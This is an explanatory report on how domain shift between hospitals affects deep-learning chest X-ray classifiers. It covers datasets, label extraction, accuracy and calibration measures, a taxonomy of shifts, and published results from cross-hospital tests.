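# Domain shift and trust in deep learning diagnosis from chest radiographs

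## Chest radiograph classifiers and how their accuracy is measured

A chest radiograph classifier is a program that takes a chest X-ray and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each abnormality on a fixed list. Developers build current classifiers by deep learning, in which they feed a neural network many thousands of radiographs with recorded diagnoses and adjust its weights until its output closely matches those diagnoses. A hospital that adopts a classifier built elsewhere therefore uses it on patients and X-ray machines whose images were not in the training data. Pooch, Ballester and Barros (2019) argued in *Can we trust deep learning based diagnosis?* that health care providers should know how a classifier performs outside its original data before they trust it as a second opinion.

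Suppose a clinician opens a radiograph and a program displays "pneumonia, 87%" beside it. The developers trained the program at another hospital and published a high accuracy for it. What the clinician can conclude about this patient from the published accuracy depends on what the 87% estimates and how the developers tested the program.

### From the X-ray to a score

X-rays pass through the chest onto a detector. Air lets most of them through and looks dark on the image; bone, fluid and the heart absorb more and look pale. A frontal view is either posteroanterior (PA) or anteroposterior (AP). For a PA view, the patient usually stands with the chest against the detector, and the beam enters from the back. Patients too ill to stand usually get an AP view, often from a portable machine at the bedside, with the detector behind them. A lateral view shows the chest from the side.

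The heart lies toward the front of the chest, so in an AP view it is farther from the detector and casts a larger shadow. *PadChest* (Bustos, Salinas and colleagues, 2019) warns that a network trained on few AP images may mistake this larger shadow for cardiomegaly, an abnormally large heart. Posture also changes how fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) appears. The fluid typically forms a curved upper edge when the patient stands and spreads into a diffuse haze when the patient lies down.

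The standard network in this literature is DenseNet-121, a convolutional neural network with 121 layers. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) compared it with three other designs and chose it because it gave the best results. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) still used it.

An original radiograph measures roughly 2,000 by 3,000 pixels. Pooch and colleagues shrank each one to 224 by 224 and rescaled its brightness before passing it to the network. Layers of small filters then slide over the image, the early ones responding to edges and textures, the later ones to larger patterns. In a DenseNet each layer within a block receives the outputs of all earlier layers in that block. At the end there remains a 7-by-7 grid with 1,024 values at each position, and averaging over the grid gives a single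 list of 1,024 numbers, *h*, for the whole image. For each finding *c* the network takes a weighted sum of that list and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

*p_c* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z_c*)), where *z_c* = *w_c* · *h* + *b_c*.

A classifier for fourteen findings outputs a separate score for each one. The scores need not add up to 1, because one patient can have an enlarged heart, an effusion and pneumonia at the same time. This is called multi-label classification.

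Training usually starts from weights that developers have already fitted to ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. It then changes the weights so as to lower the cross-entropy loss, which for one image is the sum over findings of

−[*y_c* log *p_c* + (1 − *y_c*) log(1 − *p_c*)].

Here *y_c* is the label, 1 if the finding is recorded as present and 0 if recorded as absent. The average loss is lowest when *p_c* equals the proportion of similar images that carry the label. If a model reached this minimum, a score of 87% for pneumonia would mean that 87% of similar radiographs in the training hospital's records carry that label. What the label records differs between datasets.

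### The public datasets

*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) points out that most of the recent studies rely on four large public datasets. A fifth, VinDr-CXR, is smaller, but radiologists labeled every image in it.

| Dataset | Hospital | Period | Images | Patients | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Bethesda | 1992–2015 | 112,120 | 30,805 | Text mining of reports |
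| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital | 2002–2017 | 224,316 | 65,240 | Text mining of reports; radiologists for the validation and test sets |
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston | 2011–2016 | 377,110 | 65,379 | Text mining of reports |
| PadChest | Hospital San Juan, Alicante | 2009–2017 | 160,868 | 67,625 | Physicians for a quarter of the reports, a neural network for the rest |
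| VinDr-CXR | Hospital 108 and Hanoi Medical University Hospital | 2018–2020 | 18,000 | Not stated | Radiologists reading the images |

Later papers disagree on some of these counts. For instance, Pooch and colleagues report 32,717 patients for ChestX-ray14, but that is the count for its smaller predecessor, which Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) introduced in *ChestX-ray8*.

The datasets also differ in their patients. The NIH Clinical Center is the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health, and NIH (2017) described its dataset as including many people with advanced lung disease. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) explain in *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs* that the Boston dataset covers everyone who had a chest radiograph in the emergency department, and includes all the chest radiographs those people had anywhere in the hospital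 over the same years. About a third of the images in that dataset are portable AP views. The Hanoi dataset has none, because Nguyen, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *VinDr-CXR*, kept only PA views of adults and used a small network to discard children's, lateral and low-quality images.

### How a report becomes a label

Radiologists dictate a free-text report on each examination. Rereading hundreds of thousands of images for research would take them far too long, so the teams that built the large datasets wrote programs that extract labels from the existing reports.

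The program that Irvin and colleagues built for CheXpert labels reports in three stages. It first searches each report's closing summary for phrases from a list that radiologists compiled. Next it classifies each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, using rules about the grammar of the sentence. It checks for hedges before negations, because the word "exclude" in "cannot exclude pneumothorax" would otherwise trigger a negation rule. Finally, it combines the mentions of each finding into one label. The label is positive if any mention is positive, uncertain if none is positive but at least one is uncertain, and negative if all are negative. If the report never mentions the finding, the label stays blank.

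Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, ran the same program and a second one, NegBio, on the Boston reports. Wang and colleagues had earlier used a simpler method for the NIH reports, dropping uncertain mentions.

In the CheXpert training data, 15,658 examinations have an uncertain pneumonia label and only 4,576 have a positive one. If developers count the uncertain labels as negative, as Pooch and colleagues did, 2.4% of the training examinations are labeled positive for pneumonia. Counting them as positive raises that to 10.8%. The labeling programs also make clear mistakes. For example, Rafferty and Rajan traced one positive pneumonia label to the sentence "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia."

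Even a perfect program would record only what the radiologist wrote. Bustos and colleagues class pneumonia as a differential diagnosis, which also depends on symptoms, physical examination and laboratory tests, and they had no access to health records that could confirm it. Irvin and colleagues call it a clinical diagnosis and included the label to mark images that suggested infection. Nguyen and colleagues had radiologists label the images directly, but without clinical information. In all these datasets, "pneumonia" therefore means that the image looked like pneumonia to a radiologist.

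### Accuracy measures on 1,000 patients

Suppose a hospital runs a classifier on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are labeled as having pneumonia. The classifier gives only four different scores, which keeps the arithmetic short. The numbers are invented.

| Score for pneumonia | Patients with pneumonia | Patients without | Share with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| 69% | 30 | 120 | 20% |
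| 40% | 20 | 270 | 7% |
| 17% | 10 | 450 | 2% |
| All | 100 | 900 | 10% |

To turn a score into a yes or no, someone picks a threshold, and the classifier reports the finding when the score is above it. With a threshold of 50%, it reports pneumonia in the 250 patients in the top two rows.

- **Sensitivity** is the share of patients with pneumonia whom the classifier flags: 70 of 100, or 70%.
- **Specificity** is the share of patients without pneumonia whom it leaves unflagged: 720 of 900, or 80%.
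- **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged patients who have pneumonia: 70 of 250, or 28%.

Raising the threshold to 80% leaves only the top row flagged. Sensitivity falls to 40%, while specificity rises to 93% and positive predictive value rises to 40%. Any threshold trades missed cases against false alarms, and the positive predictive value also depends on how common pneumonia is among the patients.

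Most papers lead with the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the finding scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting half. The table's 100 patients with pneumonia and 900 without form 90,000 such pairs. Each pneumonia patient in the top row scores higher than the 840 patients without pneumonia in the lower rows and ties with 60, for a count of 840 + 30 = 870. The same calculation gives 780 for each pneumonia patient in the second row, 585 in the third and 225 in the last. The total is 72,150, so the AUC is 72,150 / 90,000, or about 0.80, compared with 0.5 for random scoring.

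The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay at 0.80 if the 87%, 69%, 40% and 17% in the table were replaced with 40%, 20%, 7% and 2%. Yet the new scores are accurate as probabilities, while the old ones are far too high. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. In this example, a patient whose result reads "pneumonia, 87%" has a 40% chance of pneumonia, and the clinician could not detect the difference from the AUC, however high it was.

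Ordinary training choices can produce this kind of gap. Because most images lack any given finding, Wang and colleagues gave positive labels extra weight in the loss, and the AUC for pneumonia in their first dataset rose from 0.52 to 0.63. Extra weight also inflates the scores. If one patient in ten has pneumonia and the weights make patients with and without it count equally overall, the optimal score has nine times the true odds. A true probability of 40% (odds of 2 to 3) then becomes a score of 86% (odds of 6 to 1). Developers can correct this afterward. Irvin and colleagues tried Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve from raw scores to observed labels. Any such correction needs labeled images and is fitted to the patients in them.

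Published averages also do not show how much accuracy varies between findings or how often a network's flags match the labels. When Pooch and colleagues trained and tested DenseNet-121 on ChestX-ray14, its AUC was 0.91 for cardiomegaly and 0.76 for pneumonia. Chapagai and colleagues reached a mean AUC of 0.847 across 14 findings on the same dataset. They then set thresholds on separate NIH images and counted the flags for 12 findings (two of them merged into one category). The network raised 19,862 flags on test images from the NIH, the hospital that had supplied the training data, and only 35.8% of those flags agreed with the labels.

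### Internal and external tests

All these measures are calculated on images that developers keep out of training. For ChestX-ray14, Wang and colleagues divided the patients at random into a training set (about 70%), a validation set for tuning (10%) and a test set (20%). They kept all images of one patient in the same set so that the network could not score well by recognizing patients from its training images. A test on unseen patients from the source hospital is called an internal test, and it reveals whether a network has merely memorized its training images.

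Internal testing also relies on the assumption, stated by Pooch and colleagues, that training and test data are independent draws from the same distribution. Suppose images and labels follow a distribution *P_S* at the source hospital and *P_T* at the clinician's hospital. As the test set grows, the average error on it approaches the expected error under *P_S*, but the clinician needs the expected error under *P_T*. The two errors are equal if the distributions are equal. They may also agree when the distributions differ, but the internal test gives no grounds for expecting this, and adding more test patients from the source hospital only makes the estimate of the error under *P_S* more precise.

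Random splitting ensures that test patients come from the same distribution as training patients. Both groups were treated in the same wards and imaged on the same machines in the same years, and the same program labeled their reports. Future patients may come from a different distribution, even at the source hospital, and the NIH dataset has no images from after 2015.

An external test applies the finished classifier to patients from another hospital. Chapagai and colleagues tested their NIH-trained network, with the same thresholds, on radiographs from Stanford and Hanoi. PA views made up 62% of the NIH test images, 16% of the Stanford images with a recorded view and all of the Hanoi images. The NIH reference labels came from text mining, while those at the other two sites were the consensus of several radiologists, so a change in measured accuracy could be due to the patients, the images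 or the labels.

An external result is also specific to the hospital where the classifier was tested, and a third hospital may differ from both the internal and external test sites. The most useful published figure for a clinician who sees "pneumonia, 87%" on the screen would be the share of patients with scores near 87% who had pneumonia, at a hospital with similar patients and machines. A mean AUC from an internal test does not provide this figure.

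## What domain shift is and the forms it takes

Domain shift is any difference between the joint distribution of radiographs *X* and their labels *Y* at the source hospital, *P_S*(*X*, *Y*), and at the target hospital, *P_T*(*X*, *Y*). The joint distribution describes how often each kind of image occurs and how often each label goes with it, and two hospitals can differ in either respect.

Pooch and colleagues define domain shift more narrowly. They compare only the distributions of the images, *P_S*(*X*) and *P_T*(*X*), and expect a network to perform as it did in training when the two are close. Yet they also count differences in disease frequency as part of domain shift, and they name the method of label extraction as one possible cause. A change in disease frequency usually alters the distribution of images, because more sick patients means more images with signs of disease, but a change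 in labeling can leave the images unchanged.

Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, describe a case in which the same X-rays had two sets of labels, because radiologists had relabeled many NIH images for a public competition on pneumonia detection. For pneumonia, the agreement between the two sets was only 10%, measured by the F1 score (the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, with one set taken as the truth). Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions, since the competition's radiologists marked any lung opacity and Cohen and colleagues counted those marks as pneumonia. But hospitals can differ in the same way, and a network trained on one set of labels will do badly when tested against the other. A definition of domain shift based only on *P*(*X*) would exclude this case,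 because the images are the same and only the labels differ.

### Five places where a change can enter

In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) proposed a taxonomy that later papers on chest radiographs have adopted. They added a third variable, *Z*, for the patient's actual anatomy, which nobody observes directly and which the radiograph measures imperfectly. Including *Z* separates changes in patients' bodies from changes in how a machine images them, although both alter the radiographs.

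| Shift | What changes | Chest radiograph example |
|---|---|---|
| Population | *P*(*Z*), the mix of anatomies | A network trained on the Hanoi images, which show only adults, meets children |
| Acquisition | *P*(*X*\|*Z*), how anatomy becomes an image | The training images were PA views, but the target hospital takes portable AP views |
| Prevalence | *P*(*Y*), how common the finding is | Pneumonia becomes more frequent in winter |
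| Manifestation | *P*(*Z*\|*Y*), what the disease does to the body | Patients come to the hospital later, when pneumonia has spread through more of the lung |
| Annotation | *P*(*Y*\|*X*), which label the same image receives | One department calls a faint haze pneumonia and another does not |

Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *RadEdit*, treat a change in the devices that accompany a disease as a form of manifestation shift. Their example is pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest drain. They trained a classifier on a dataset in which only 1% of images showed a drain without a pneumothorax. They then took images that showed both and used a generative image model to erase the pneumothorax but leave the drain. The classifier's accuracy was 93.3% on test images from the same dataset and 17.9% on the 628 edited images.

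Flaws in the editing could explain some of that fall. But a second classifier, which had also learned to outline pneumothoraces and drains, still reached 81.7% on the edited images, so most of the fall probably comes from the first classifier's reliance on the drain. A drain is not ordinarily considered anatomy, so the example fits the taxonomy only if *Z* covers everything inside the chest.

### Predicting causes and predicting effects

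Which of these shifts can occur depends on whether the image causes the label or the label causes the image. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, call a task causal if it predicts an effect from its cause, and anticausal if it predicts a cause from its effect. To tell which kind a task is, Castro and colleagues ask whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. Editing a radiograph would not change the result of a sputum culture, so predicting culture-confirmed pneumonia is anticausal, but it could well change a radiologist's reading, so predicting that reading is causal.

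The distinction matters because Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect carries no information about how often the cause occurs. Under this assumption, if only the frequency of the cause changes, the probability of the effect given the cause stays the same.

In an anticausal task, *P*(*X*|*Y*) therefore stays the same when a disease becomes more common, and *P*(*Y*|*X*), which the network estimates, has to change. In a causal task, *P*(*Y*|*X*) stays the same when the mix of images changes. The two kinds of task break the joint distribution into different pieces:

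- causal: *P*(*X*, *Y*, *Z*) = *P*(*Z*) *P*(*X*|*Z*) *P*(*Y*|*X*)
- anticausal: *P*(*X*, *Y*, *Z*) = *P*(*Y*) *P*(*Z*|*Y*) *P*(*X*|*Z*)

Hospitals can differ in each factor. Population and annotation shift apply to causal tasks, prevalence and manifestation shift to anticausal tasks, and acquisition shift to both.

Labels mined from reports do not fit neatly into either scheme. A report depends on the image, but the radiologist may also have relied on blood tests or other results, as Castro and colleagues point out. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) handles this more flexibly, with diagrams in which the patient's true condition affects both the image and the label, and the label is only a noisy stand-in for the condition.

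Suppose a pneumonia outbreak begins after a classifier has been trained on radiologists' reports. If radiologists judge by the image alone, they will label the same haze the same way as before the outbreak, so *P*(*Y*|*X*) stays the same and the classifier can still predict their labels correctly. But the haze is now more likely to be pneumonia, so the classifier's score is too low as an estimate of the probability of disease. If the radiologists know about the outbreak and write "pneumonia" more readily, the score will also be too low as a prediction of their labels.

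### Covariate, label and concept shift

Machine learning has older names for changes of this kind, and much of the literature on radiographs uses them.

- **Covariate shift**: *P*(*X*) changes and *P*(*Y*|*X*) stays the same.
- **Label shift**: *P*(*Y*) changes and *P*(*X*|*Y*) stays the same.
- **Concept shift**: *P*(*Y*|*X*) itself changes, because the same image now calls for a different label.

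Castro and colleagues match these roughly to population, prevalence and annotation shift. They match manifestation shift to "conditional shift" and acquisition shift to "domain shift", a term they use much more narrowly than this report does.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, illustrate label shift with a pneumonia classifier trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the same classifier reports it in 5% of patients. If pneumonia looks the same in both months, Bayes' rule gives the new odds for any image *x*:

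*P_T*(1|*x*) / *P_T*(0|*x*) = *r* × *P_S*(1|*x*) / *P_S*(0|*x*).

Here *r* is the overall odds of pneumonia at the target divided by the overall odds at the source. In the invented example of 1,000 patients, 10% had pneumonia, and those with a score of 87% had a 40% chance of it, or odds of 2:3. If pneumonia rises to 25% of patients, the overall odds rise from 1:9 to 1:3, so *r* is 3. A patient with the same image now has odds of 2:1, or a 67% chance. A hospital that knows the new frequency can recalculate the scores.

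Label shift therefore changes *P*(*Y*|*X*). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes an exception for labels that the image fully determines, because multiplying odds of zero or infinity by *r* has no effect. Some papers define label shift incorrectly. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) states that label shift preserves *P*(*Y*|*X*), which is the condition for covariate shift. The paper's own method resamples reference images to match a new disease frequency, which works only if *P*(*X*|*Y*) stays the same. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) gives the correct definition.

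Roschewitz and colleagues also class a change of scanner as covariate shift. That is correct only if *P*(*Y*|*X*), the probability of a diagnosis given the image, stays the same, and it may not. For example, an AP view enlarges the heart's shadow, so a shadow wide enough to suggest an enlarged heart on a PA view may come from a normal heart on an AP view. If the view can't be identified from the image, *P*(*Y*|*X*) has changed. If it can, *P*(*Y*|*X*) may stay the same, but the training set may have contained few images from the new view.

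Even pure covariate shift can do harm. Schölkopf and colleagues explain that learning from limited data favors simple rules that fit the common training images, and those rules may fit the target's images badly. Castro and colleagues add that there is no guarantee for kinds of patients missing from the training data.

Researchers disagree about which shift matters most for chest radiographs. Cohen and colleagues criticize earlier work, including that of Pooch and colleagues, for treating *P*(*Y*|*X*) as constant, and argue that the labels cause more trouble than the images. Besides the relabeled NIH images, they cite a study in which three readers disagreed about "airspace opacity" in 10% of images. By contrast, the two programs that labeled the Boston reports disagreed on at most 2.6% of them for any finding. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the problem is probably differences between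 radiologists, which better labeling software would not remove.

They also observe that over half of the findings transferred well between datasets while the rest varied widely, which they would not expect if only the images had shifted. But a shift in the images could also affect findings unequally, since a change in image quality could hide a small nodule and leave a large heart visible. The relabeled images are better evidence because in that comparison the X-rays were identical.

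### Overfitting, selection bias and drift

An overfitted network has failed to learn the source distribution, and an internal test reveals this. Domain shift can harm even a network that has not overfitted. Jones and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary "perfect" model that makes no errors on its source data but would still reproduce whatever is peculiar to those data.

Selection bias can cause a mismatch. Castro and colleagues use the term only for training data drawn from the right population by a process that favors some patients or images over others. The training distribution is then *P*(*X*, *Y* | *S* = 1), where *S* = 1 marks the cases included in the training data.

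The effect of selection depends on the criteria used. Discarding blurred images, as was done for the Hanoi dataset, resembles acquisition shift. Recruiting patients by diagnosis resembles prevalence shift. If selection depends on both the image and the label, it can create an association that does not exist in the population.

Pérez-García and colleagues reproduced an extreme case of the last kind. They trained a COVID-19 classifier on positive images from a Spanish dataset and negative images from Boston, so any feature that identified an image's source also predicted its label. The classifier was 99.1% accurate on test images from the same two sources, but 5.5% accurate on 2,774 Spanish images from which they had edited out the signs of COVID-19. They call this acquisition shift because the classifier relied on differences in how the hospitals made their images.

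Drift is domain shift within one hospital over time. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) defines it as any change in the joint distribution between two dates, though some authors count only changes in the images. A single odd image, such as a knee radiograph sent to a chest classifier by mistake, is not drift. That image can be set aside, while drift may require retraining or withdrawing the classifier.

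### Three hard cases

A new X-ray machine in an intensive care unit can cause one kind of shift or several. If the training data already included radiographs of the unit's patients from an older portable machine, the new one causes little besides an acquisition shift. Rescaling brightness and resolution to match the old images may be enough to correct it. But if the unit bought the machine because its patients had been too ill to be moved for an X-ray, the hospital will begin to image people it never imaged before. Their bodies differ from those of earlier patients (population shift), and fluid in the lungs is more common among them (prevalence shift). The labels may change too. If radiologists write only "no change since yesterday" about a patient they see every morning, a labeling program that searches for named findings will leave the label blank.

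The hospital might notice only that scores for edema, fluid in the lung tissue, have risen. More edema would raise them, but so might a scanner that makes lungs look paler. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that adjusting scores for disease frequency when the images have changed can badly damage calibration, and that harmonizing the images doesn't correct for a real change in frequency. They built software to tell whether the images or the disease frequency has changed.

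The survey by Dombrowski and colleagues uses a pandemic as an example of covariate shift, label shift and concept shift, and all three uses are defensible for COVID-19 in 2020. A new disease changes the mix of patients and images, which is covariate shift. Pneumonia also becomes more common, so a patient with the same signs is more likely to have it, which is label shift. Radiologists who once read certain patchy, hazy areas as bacterial pneumonia may now read them as COVID-19 pneumonia, which is concept shift. If the classifier has one output for pneumonia of any kind, there is also a manifestation shift, because the typical pneumonia looks different from before.

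Adjusting for label frequency deals with only one of these changes. The method of Lipton and colleagues requires every label in the target data to also occur in the training data, and no 2019 dataset contains a case of COVID-19. Adding an output for the new disease requires new labelled images. If the meaning of the old labels has changed, someone has to relabel the old images.

Suppose a department tells its radiologists to write "airspace opacity" instead of "consolidation", the term for lung tissue in which fluid or other material has replaced the air. The patients, machines and images stay the same, but a program that extracts labels from the reports now finds far fewer cases of consolidation. This is an annotation shift. The classifier gives each image the same score as before and no patient is worse off, but the classifier seems to raise more false alarms when measured against the new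 labels.

The remedy is to update the program's list of phrases. Retraining on the new labels would teach the network to miss consolidation, and lowering its scores to match the apparent fall in frequency would be nearly as bad. If the department had changed its criteria along with the word and now required a denser shadow, the labels would reflect a new clinical judgment, and the hospital would have to decide which standard the classifier should follow.

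Report wording can also affect a classifier trained on data from several hospitals. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, imagine a labeling program that handles reports in one language better than in another. To test the effect of such uneven errors, they changed a quarter of the positive labels to negative in one group of patients in several medical image datasets. Where a network could easily tell the groups apart from the images, accuracy fell mainly in the mislabeled group. Chest radiographs were among the easiest images to tell apart by group, with an AUC of at least 0.98 for distinguishing men from women. If a network can recognize hospitals as easily, it could learn each hospital's labeling errors separately.

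Label counts alone rarely show which kind of shift has occurred. In the training sets used by Pooch and colleagues, about a quarter of the Stanford images are labeled positive for edema, compared with roughly one in 600 of the Alicante images. Stanford may have had sicker patients, the radiologists in Alicante may have mentioned edema less often, or the labeling methods may have assigned different labels to similar reports. Jones and colleagues stress that different causal explanations can fit the same data equally well. Choosing between them requires information about how each hospital selected its patients, made its images and wrote its reports.

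## How much accuracy is lost at another hospital

The most direct way to measure how much accuracy a network loses at another hospital is to train the same design at several hospitals and test each copy at all of them. Pooch and colleagues did this with four large public datasets: ChestX-ray14 from the NIH, CheXpert from Stanford, MIMIC-CXR from Boston and PadChest from Alicante. They trained a DenseNet-121 on each dataset with the same settings and calculated each network's AUC on held-out patients from all four hospitals.

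First they had to make the datasets comparable. The NIH dataset contains only frontal views, so they dropped the lateral views from the other three. That left 249,995 images from Boston, 191,229 from Stanford and 111,176 from Alicante. They reported AUCs only for the eight labels that all four datasets share: atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), cardiomegaly, consolidation, edema, lesion, pneumonia, pneumothorax and "no finding". Some of these labels matched only after merging, such as "lesion", for which they combined the NIH labels for nodules and masses.

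The table gives the mean AUC over the eight labels, with the internal tests in bold.

| Trained at | Tested at NIH | Tested at Stanford | Tested in Boston | Tested in Alicante |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | **0.834** | 0.682 | 0.741 | 0.793 |
| Stanford | 0.793 | **0.804** | 0.786 | 0.816 |
| Boston | 0.801 | 0.763 | **0.828** | 0.823 |
| Alicante | 0.729 | 0.676 | 0.714 | **0.830** |

### Two ways to count the loss

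The NIH network scores 0.834 on NIH images and 0.682 on Stanford images, a drop of 0.152. Part of that drop is probably because the Stanford test is harder, since Stanford's own network scores only 0.804 on the same images. The NIH network scores 0.122 lower than the Stanford network there.

A clinician who has seen the published AUC can use the fall of 0.152, read along a row of the table, to judge how far the classifier will fall short of it. The gap of 0.122, read down a column, is more useful to a hospital that could train its own network and wants to know how much performance it would lose by importing one. Pooch and colleagues mostly make this second comparison.

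The two losses can differ in sign. The Stanford network's AUC is 0.012 higher in Alicante than at home, but 0.014 lower than that of the network trained in Alicante. Over all twelve pairs of hospitals, the loss ranges from −0.012 to 0.153 along the rows and from 0.007 to 0.128 down the columns. Both average 0.064 because both methods subtract the same twelve external AUCs from the same four internal ones.

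The AUC for a single finding can drop more than the mean AUC across findings. The NIH network's AUC for cardiomegaly drops from 0.910 on NIH radiographs to 0.723 on radiographs from Boston. Its AUC for pneumonia drops from 0.757 to 0.597 on radiographs from Stanford, where a network trained on Stanford data reaches 0.762.

The local network was the best of the four for all eight labels on the Stanford and Boston test sets, for seven at the NIH, and for only two in Alicante, probably because Alicante had too few examples to train on. Its training set has 163 images labeled positive for pneumothorax, compared with 12,583 at Stanford. The Stanford network detected pneumothorax better in Alicante than the local one did (AUC 0.873 against 0.828), but the test set there has only 33 positive images. Pooch and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but by the usual approximation, an AUC of 0.83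 from 33 positives has a 95% interval of about 0.74 to 0.91, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

They recommend the Stanford and Boston datasets for training because networks trained on them lost the least accuracy on other datasets. These datasets are also the largest, have similar distributions of pixel brightness, and were labeled by the same program. The experiment can't show which of these properties helped.

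### Results from other hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues had earlier run a smaller study with the same design, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). They trained one DenseNet-121 model on images from the NIH and another on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They tested how well both models detected pneumonia in images from the two hospitals and from outpatients at a hospital network in Indiana.

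| Trained at | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | **0.750** | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | **0.802** | 0.756 |

Each network did significantly worse at the other's hospital. Which one transferred better depends on what it is compared with. Compared with its own performance at its own hospital (along the rows), the Mount Sinai network lost more, 0.085 against the NIH network's 0.055. Compared with the local network (down the columns), the Mount Sinai network did much better, trailing by 0.033 at the NIH while the NIH network trailed by 0.107 at Mount Sinai.

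Neither network's accuracy fell significantly in Indiana, but only 39 images there showed pneumonia. The 95% interval for the NIH network there runs from 0.644 to 0.807, so its accuracy could have fallen by 0.1 or risen.

Mount Sinai differed from the other two sites in several ways. About 80% of its images with a recorded type came from portable machines, mostly on inpatient wards. Its labeling program also counted a report as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of images were labeled positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Zech and colleagues name sicker patients and looser labels as possible causes of that difference, but they had too little information about the patients to separate their effects.

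A later study, *CheXternal* (Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues, 2021), found no average loss. It took eight classifiers that different teams had entered in a public competition on the Stanford data and ran them, unchanged, on 420 NIH images. It measured performance by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between a classifier's yes-or-no answers and the reference labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Averaged over five findings, the classifiers scored 0.570 on the Stanford images and 0.578 on the NIH images. Radiologists scored 0.568 on the Stanford images, and a different group scored 0.537 on the NIH images.

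Comparing the classifiers with radiologists helps show whether a lower score reflects poor transfer or harder images. For cardiomegaly, the classifiers' score fell from 0.643 to 0.517, but the radiologists' score also fell, from 0.566 to 0.492, so the NIH images were probably harder to judge. For consolidation, both groups' scores rose.

This is a favorable case, though, because competition entries are likely to be better than an average network. The 420 images were also not an ordinary sample of NIH patients, since they were selected to include at least 50 cases of each finding. The MCC depends on how common a finding is, so comparing classifiers with radiologists on the same images is safer than comparing hospitals.

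Chandrashekar, Goethert and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test in *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification in a Veterans Healthcare Administration*. They applied a DenseNet-121 trained on the Boston data to more than 259,000 images taken between 2010 and 2022 in the health system for US military veterans. Of 14 labels, only "enlarged cardiomediastinum", a widening of the heart and the central part of the chest, showed more than a minimal shift. Cohen and colleagues note that this is also the label on which the Boston dataset's labeling program agreed least with a radiologist who checked a sample of the reports, with an F1 score of 0.462. Within the veterans' data, performance varied more with the year of the examination than with the patient's age or sex.

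In the most recent test, mean AUC fell at Stanford and rose in Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer (a network that divides the image into patches and learns which patches to relate to each other) at the NIH. On the eight findings that the Stanford labels cover, the DenseNet's mean AUC fell from 0.857 at the NIH to 0.824 at Stanford, and the transformer's fell from 0.844 to 0.803. On the ten findings they could evaluate in Hanoi, the DenseNet's mean AUC rose from 0.829 to 0.893 and the transformer's from 0.817 to 0.886. Each model has two NIH figures because the two lists of findings differ. The thresholds chosen at the NIH transferred far worse than one would expect from these AUCs.

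Chapagai and colleagues think accuracy rose in Hanoi because the labels were cleaner, having come from a panel of radiologists. The images may also have been easier to classify, because the Hanoi dataset excludes AP views and low-quality images. Without a network trained in Hanoi, nobody can say how much better a local one would have done on the same images.

Elsewhere in radiology, average losses are also small, with a few large ones. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen et al., 2025) reviewed six studies of CT and MRI and found a median fall in AUC of about 0.03. It cites an earlier review of 86 deep learning algorithms, of which 81% did worse on external data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10.

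### External AUCs near chance

Rafferty and Rajan trained seven network designs on each of the four datasets that Pooch and colleagues had used, and got far worse results. The 28 internal AUCs ranged from 0.74 to 0.94, but 31 of the 84 external AUCs were below 0.55, barely better than random scoring.

Networks trained in Boston and tested at Stanford show how far apart the two studies are.

| | Pooch and colleagues | Rafferty and Rajan |
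|---|---|---|
| Views | PA and AP | PA only |
| Boston images, before splitting | 249,995 | At most 35,892 |
| Balancing of common and rare labels | None described | Undersampling before the split |
| Labels averaged | Eight | Six, including pleural effusion |
| Networks | DenseNet-121 | Seven, including DenseNet-161 |
| AUC in Boston | 0.828 | 0.760 to 0.893 |
| AUC at Stanford | 0.763 | 0.498 to 0.582 |

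None of these differences easily explains an AUC of 0.5. Restricting the data to PA views removes one source of acquisition shift, so it should have made transfer easier. The smaller training set could hurt, but the networks trained on it did well on images from their own hospital. The undersampling method, one-sided selection, discards images from the most common class, mainly those that closely resemble another class or add little new information. That probably made the tests easier at both hospitals. Different label definitions can't be the main cause either, because the same program labeled the reports at both.

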